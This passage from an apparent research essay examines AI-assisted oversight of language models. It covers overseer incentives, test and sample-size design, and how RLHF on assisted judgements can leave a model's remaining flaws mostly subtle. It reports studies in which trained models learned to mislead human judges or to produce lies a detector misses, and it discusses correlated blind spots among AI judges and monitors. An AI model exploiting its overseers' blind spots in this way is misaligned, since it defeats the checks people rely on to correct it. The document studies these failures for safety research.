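All these procedures depend on the overseer making an effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to a summary of their research in Knowledge at Wharton. A company might then rationally give up on oversight and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

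A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an employer can see only whether an error gets through, and pays the overseer an amount $w$ for each output that causes no trouble. The AI errs at rate $m$. Careful checking costs the overseer effort worth $k$ and catches a share $h$ of the errors. An overseer who doesn't check loses the payment with probability $m$, and one who does check loses it with probability $m(1-h)$. Checking is worth the effort only if

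$$w\,m\,h \ge k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \ge \frac{k}{m\,h}$$

If checking an output costs 50 cents of effort and catches half the errors, the payment has to be \$10 per output when the AI errs 10% of the time and \$100 when it errs 1% of the time. The employer owes this on nearly every output. Subtle flaws raise the payment further, because checking catches fewer of them. If checking catches a tenth of the errors instead of half, the payment at a 1% error rate rises to \$500.

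An employer can reward vigilance more cheaply by planting known flaws in some of the outputs. If one output in ten has a planted flaw and the employer pays \$10 for each one caught, an overseer who catches half of them earns an average of 50 cents per output, enough to cover the effort of checking. As long as planted and real flaws look alike, overseers will search for both in the same way. But they may learn to recognise the planted ones, and they will object to everything unless the employer penalises false alarms.

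More pay doesn't guarantee better judgement, as the bonuses for fact-checkers showed. The Wharton summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. An organisation could then spend its money on the cases where checking is most likely to find them.

### Testing for losses on subtle flaws

None of these experiments used a separate group of unaided people to measure how hard each case was, so none can show whether a remedy protects judgement on the cases people find hardest. A test that could show this would start with some sound outputs and some with known flaws. Experts can plant the flaws or confirm ones that a model made by itself. The test should include both kinds, because a model's own flaws can be included only if someone has noticed them.

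The researchers then run the assistant once on every output and save its responses, so that all aided participants see the same help and the researchers know which flaws it named. Next, a group of people reviews the outputs without the assistant, and the researchers grade each flaw's difficulty by how many of them miss it. This group has to be fairly large, because with only ten people, a flaw that 60% of people would catch has a one in six chance of being caught by four or fewer and so looking harder than it is. Finally, the researchers assign new people at random to work with or without the assistant.

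Participants should have to say what the flaw is. If they gave only a verdict, someone who objected for the wrong reason would count as a success, as may have happened with Kunar's misplaced prompts. The results should give the share of flaws caught with and without the assistant in four groups: easy and hard flaws that the assistant named, and easy and hard flaws that it didn't. They should also include false alarms on the sound outputs. Joint Activity Testing, the method used with the nurses, already does all of this except grade the cases by how hard they are for humans.

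Collecting suitable flaws is expensive because experts have to confirm each one. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this purpose. The table counts only the items that experts judged unambiguous.

| Dataset | Subject | Items | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | 222 | Models wrote the solutions and experts annotated them |
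| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 | Experts wrote the flawed solutions |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | 190 | Models wrote both correct and flawed solutions |
| Python650 | Programming | 1,266 | Models argued for and against programs, and experts annotated the arguments |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | 372 | Models wrote the solutions and experts labelled each sentence |

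Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of scalable oversight measure only whether a judge reaches the right verdict, not whether they found the real problem. Their annotations make it possible to check both. Part of the programming set consists of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. These are a good test of whether an overseer is following the reasoning or just agreeing with the conclusion.

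The datasets don't include ratings of how hard each flaw is for unaided people to find, so anyone using them would have to add those. They also focus on errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong, whereas an overseer may need to catch a bad step in an argument whose conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones will probably catch more of the flaws, leaving fewer items on which a current assistant fails.

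### How many judgements a test needs

Suppose unaided people catch 40% of the hard flaws and the researchers want to know whether an assistant lowers this to 30%. They want 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real drop of that size four times in five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 350$$

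If a tenth of the items have hard flaws, each group has to make about 3,500 judgements, which takes roughly 290 hours at five minutes each. If the assistant points out half of the hard flaws and the concern is the half it misses, each group has to make about 7,000 judgements.

A study needs little extra data to show that the loss is larger on hard flaws than on easy ones, because easy flaws are so plentiful. If people catch 80% of the easy flaws with or without the assistant, and easy flaws are nine times as common as hard ones, about 380 judgements on hard flaws per group are enough.

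These figures assume that judgements are independent, which is rarely true. Someone who misses one subtle flaw is more likely to miss the next. If each person judges ten hard flaws and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, to about 670 on hard flaws and 6,700 in all. Also, if 350 people judge the same flaw, the researchers learn a lot about that flaw but almost nothing about others. Jabbour and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for the same clinicians and patients appearing more than once, but no model can make up for testing only a few hard flaws.

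Researchers can save effort by making half the items hard, which cuts the number of items needed from 3,500 to 700. But overseers who see a flaw every few minutes stay more alert than those who see one a week, so researchers should follow up with a smaller test in which flaws appear at a realistic rate. If they find no significant drop in performance, they should also report the largest drop they can't rule out, since a small study will often miss a serious one.

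The result applies only to the version of the assistant tested. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes an editorial warning that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might miss changes in its performance after an update. The editorial recommends regular local audits, especially after updates. For an AI assistant whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, that would mean repeating at least the smaller test each time.

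## What happens when a model is trained on assisted judgements

Researchers measure an assistant's effect on a fixed set of cases. A fixed set works for a clinic, because a tumour that one reader misses doesn't make the next patient's tumour harder to see. But an AI model can change in response to its overseers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the people had an assistant, training favours outputs that they rate highly with its help, including ones whose flaws they miss.

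Suppose AI assistance raises the share of obvious flaws that overseers catch from 70% to 95% but lowers the share of subtle flaws they catch from 40% to 30%.

| 100 flaws | Caught without help | Caught with help |
|---|---|---|
| 90 obvious, 10 subtle | 67 | 88.5 |
| 10 obvious, 90 subtle | 43 | 36.5 |

A trial on the first mix would show a large benefit. If training then reverses the mix, the same assistant makes the same people worse than they would be alone. With $s$ as the share of flaws that are subtle, the gain and the loss cancel when

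$$25\,(1-s) = 10\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{25}{35} \approx 71\%$$

Simple filtering could push the mix past that point, for example if each round of training removes only the flaws that overseers catch and adds no new ones.

| Flaws left | Unaided overseers | Aided overseers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 obvious, 10 subtle | 90 obvious, 10 subtle |
| After round 1 | 27 obvious, 6 subtle | 4.5 obvious, 7 subtle |
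| After round 2 | 8.1 obvious, 3.6 subtle | 0.2 obvious, 4.9 subtle |
| After round 3 | 2.4 obvious, 2.2 subtle | almost no obvious, 3.4 subtle |
| After round 4 | 0.7 obvious, 1.3 subtle | almost no obvious, 2.4 subtle |

When overseers have the assistant's help, subtle flaws make up 61% of the model's remaining flaws after one round of training and 96% after two, so the assistant does harm from the third round on. Aided training still leaves fewer flaws in total than unaided training after three rounds, but it leaves more after four. A developer who planned to stop after two rounds would be right to use the assistant.

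Filtering is milder than training because it only removes flaws, while training can also replace one kind of flaw with another. On a task the model can't do properly, aided overseers approve an output with a subtle flaw 70% of the time and one with an obvious flaw 5% of the time. The subtle flaw is therefore 14 times as likely to be approved, compared with twice as likely when overseers have no help. Most of this increase comes from the assistant helping overseers catch obvious flaws. If help left detection of subtle flaws at the unaided rate of 40%, aided overseers would never do worse than unaided ones, whatever the mix of flaws, but a subtle flaw would still be 12 times as likely to be approved as an obvious one.

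Training also rewards correct work on tasks the model can do properly. If overseers always approve sound work, removing a subtle flaw raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points when overseers have AI assistance and by 40 when they don't. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether it is easier for the model to fix a flaw or to hide it.

### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on this question did not involve an AI assistant. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model fitted to judgements of the same task and another fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people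 checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
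| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were hardly more correct, but people approved them more often. In the first row, judges did worse than chance. Those checking programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so the decline wasn't due to less effort. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests.

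Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

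They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence.

The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said they had withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real overseers often lack the time to check a long source. That fairly describes a hard case, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model being overseen as well. Safety researchers worry about models that would know more than their overseers, and such models could often earn approval by being right. Together, the two sets of results suggest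 that training rewards persuasion most where the overseer can't check and the model can't do the task.

Other research finds the same side effect with different measures. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links uncritical agreement with users to the preference data developers train on. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

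### When the labellers have a detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closest to testing training on assisted judgements. A program stood in for the human labellers, and a lie detector served as the assistant. The program usually ranked a lie above the truth unless the detector flagged the lie. Lies made up 8% of the trained model's responses with a detector that caught 95% of lies, and 93% with one that caught 57%.

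The scores in this experiment show why an average detection rate is a poor guide. A truthful answer earned 1 point, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie lost 1. If the detector catches a share $h$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

$$2\,(1-h) - h = 2 - 3h$$

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for honesty only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a 57% detection rate, a model that lies would average about 0.3 points, so honesty should have earned more. The trained model lied anyway because it had learned to produce the kinds of lies the detector missed. The designers' calculation treated all lies as a single class, but some were much easier to detect than others.

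The training method also mattered. When the model learned only from a fixed set of answers, without trying out its own, it lied in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. This fits the explanation, because a model that never tries new answers has little chance to discover which lies go undetected.

The experiment used simulated labellers that followed a fixed rule, so it can't show whether an assistant makes human labellers worse on subtle flaws, or whether they would notice a change in the model's answers and adapt. None of the studies here ran a direct test, which would train one model on aided human judgements and another on unaided ones, then have experts count the subtle flaws in each model's answers.

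### Shared blind spots

An assistant often comes from the same family of models as the one it checks, and may even be the same model in a separate session. It may then miss a flaw for the same reason that the overseen model made it. Average accuracy hides this, just as it hid the covariance term in the 2003 model of mammography. If two models each have an error rate $e$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, then

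$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = e + \rho\,(1-e)$$

Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time make a worse pair when their errors are correlated. The second model is wrong on 10% of the cases the first gets wrong if their errors are independent, but on 55% of them if the correlation is 0.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others by its own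 answers, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Some of this agreement may have little to do with shared beliefs. A wrong option can be tempting to people as well as models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, after accounting for overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended mainly on one small model.

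Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes were after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason. They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

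Several judges don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labels for shopping products, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), on judgements of chatbot answers, report the same measure.

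| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes by the same measure, so their errors overlapped less. But people supplied the right answers in that comparison, and some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a model's "error" may be a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't share.

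*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher figure for forecasting, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three leading companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting errors correlate partly because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

### Different models as checkers

Choosing an assistant from another company should reduce the overlap in errors. In the product-labelling study, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. At those correlations, if each judge were wrong 30% of the time, a second judge from the same family would also be wrong on 67% of the first one's errors, and one from another family on 54%. If the judges' errors were independent, the figure would be 30%, so changing the family removes about a third of the excess overlap.

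All these measurements concern models answering questions or grading answers, whereas a critic looks for flaws. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, a significant difference (p = 0.006).

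This supports using different models, but two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The errors were also planted, so there was less reason to expect Claude to miss them than to miss its own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a better way to test whether models are especially likely to miss their own errors, which is to compare how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers. Without that comparison, a model that accepts almost any answer would seem especially bad at catching its own errors.

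A model can still check itself to some extent. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. The failure rate averaged 64.5%, which suggests that the knowledge was often present but unused. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to draw it out, such as comparing several attempts at a task, checking one claim at a time, and looking up a source for a disputed point. But Song found no significant benefit from moving a review into a fresh session.

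### Critics that train on subtle flaws

Developers can also train the assistant on the flaws that matter most. This worked for CriticGPT on planted bugs, but the kinds of error that one version of the critic learned to leave out of its critiques would build up in a model trained under its supervision. Developers would have to keep finding flaws that got through and adding them to the critic's training.

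The lie-detector results suggest that a sensitive enough aid can make honesty the easier strategy. But the aid must be sensitive to the flaws that the overseen model goes on to produce, and a high score on planted flaws doesn't guarantee that. None of these experiments retrained the critic as the overseen model changed, so it is unknown whether a retrained critic could keep catching the model's flaws.

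In the invented example, the critic would stop doing harm if it brought the detection of subtle flaws back to 40%, the rate at which people catch them alone. Stopping subtle flaws from building up is much harder, and unaided overseers don't achieve that either.

### What assisted overseers have to beat

People may not have time to review every output carefully without help. Suppose they can review only half of the outputs unaided, but all of them with assistance. Unaided review then catches 35% of all obvious flaws and 20% of all subtle ones, compared with 95% and 30% with assistance. Assistance catches more flaws whatever the mix of obvious and subtle ones, even though it makes people less likely to catch a subtle flaw in an output they review. Whether it saves that much time depends on the task, since AI made radiologists faster in one study but didn't speed up the code reviewers.

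The other option is to leave people out. In the fact-checking study, people and the AI checker together did better than the checker alone, but Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT could not beat CriticGPT alone. The case for keeping a person is often weak if the measure is average accuracy.

Training strengthens the case for using human and AI overseers together, because a model learns to exploit an AI overseer's blind spots. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share weaknesses with the systems they monitor and remain open to deception. In their transcripts of agents with hidden aims, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI noticed sabotage buried in routine operations. Because they notice different things, a flaw is harder to hide from both than from either alone.

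That protection depends on people still making different mistakes from the AI. An assistant that gives everyone the same suggestions can remove it, as probably happened with Xu's raters. So an assistant can make each overseer more accurate and still leave a trained model with fewer obstacles.

Developers could keep some of the difference by having a few people review outputs without assistance and leaving their judgements out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend similar held-out checks to see whether a model has adapted to its detector. If unaided reviewers began to find more real flaws than aided reviewers in the same outputs, the mix would have shifted far enough for the assistant to do harm overall. With the reversed mix in the example, unaided reviewers catch 43% of flaws and aided reviewers catch 36.5%. Each group would have to judge roughly 900 flawed outputs to have a good chance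 of detecting that gap.
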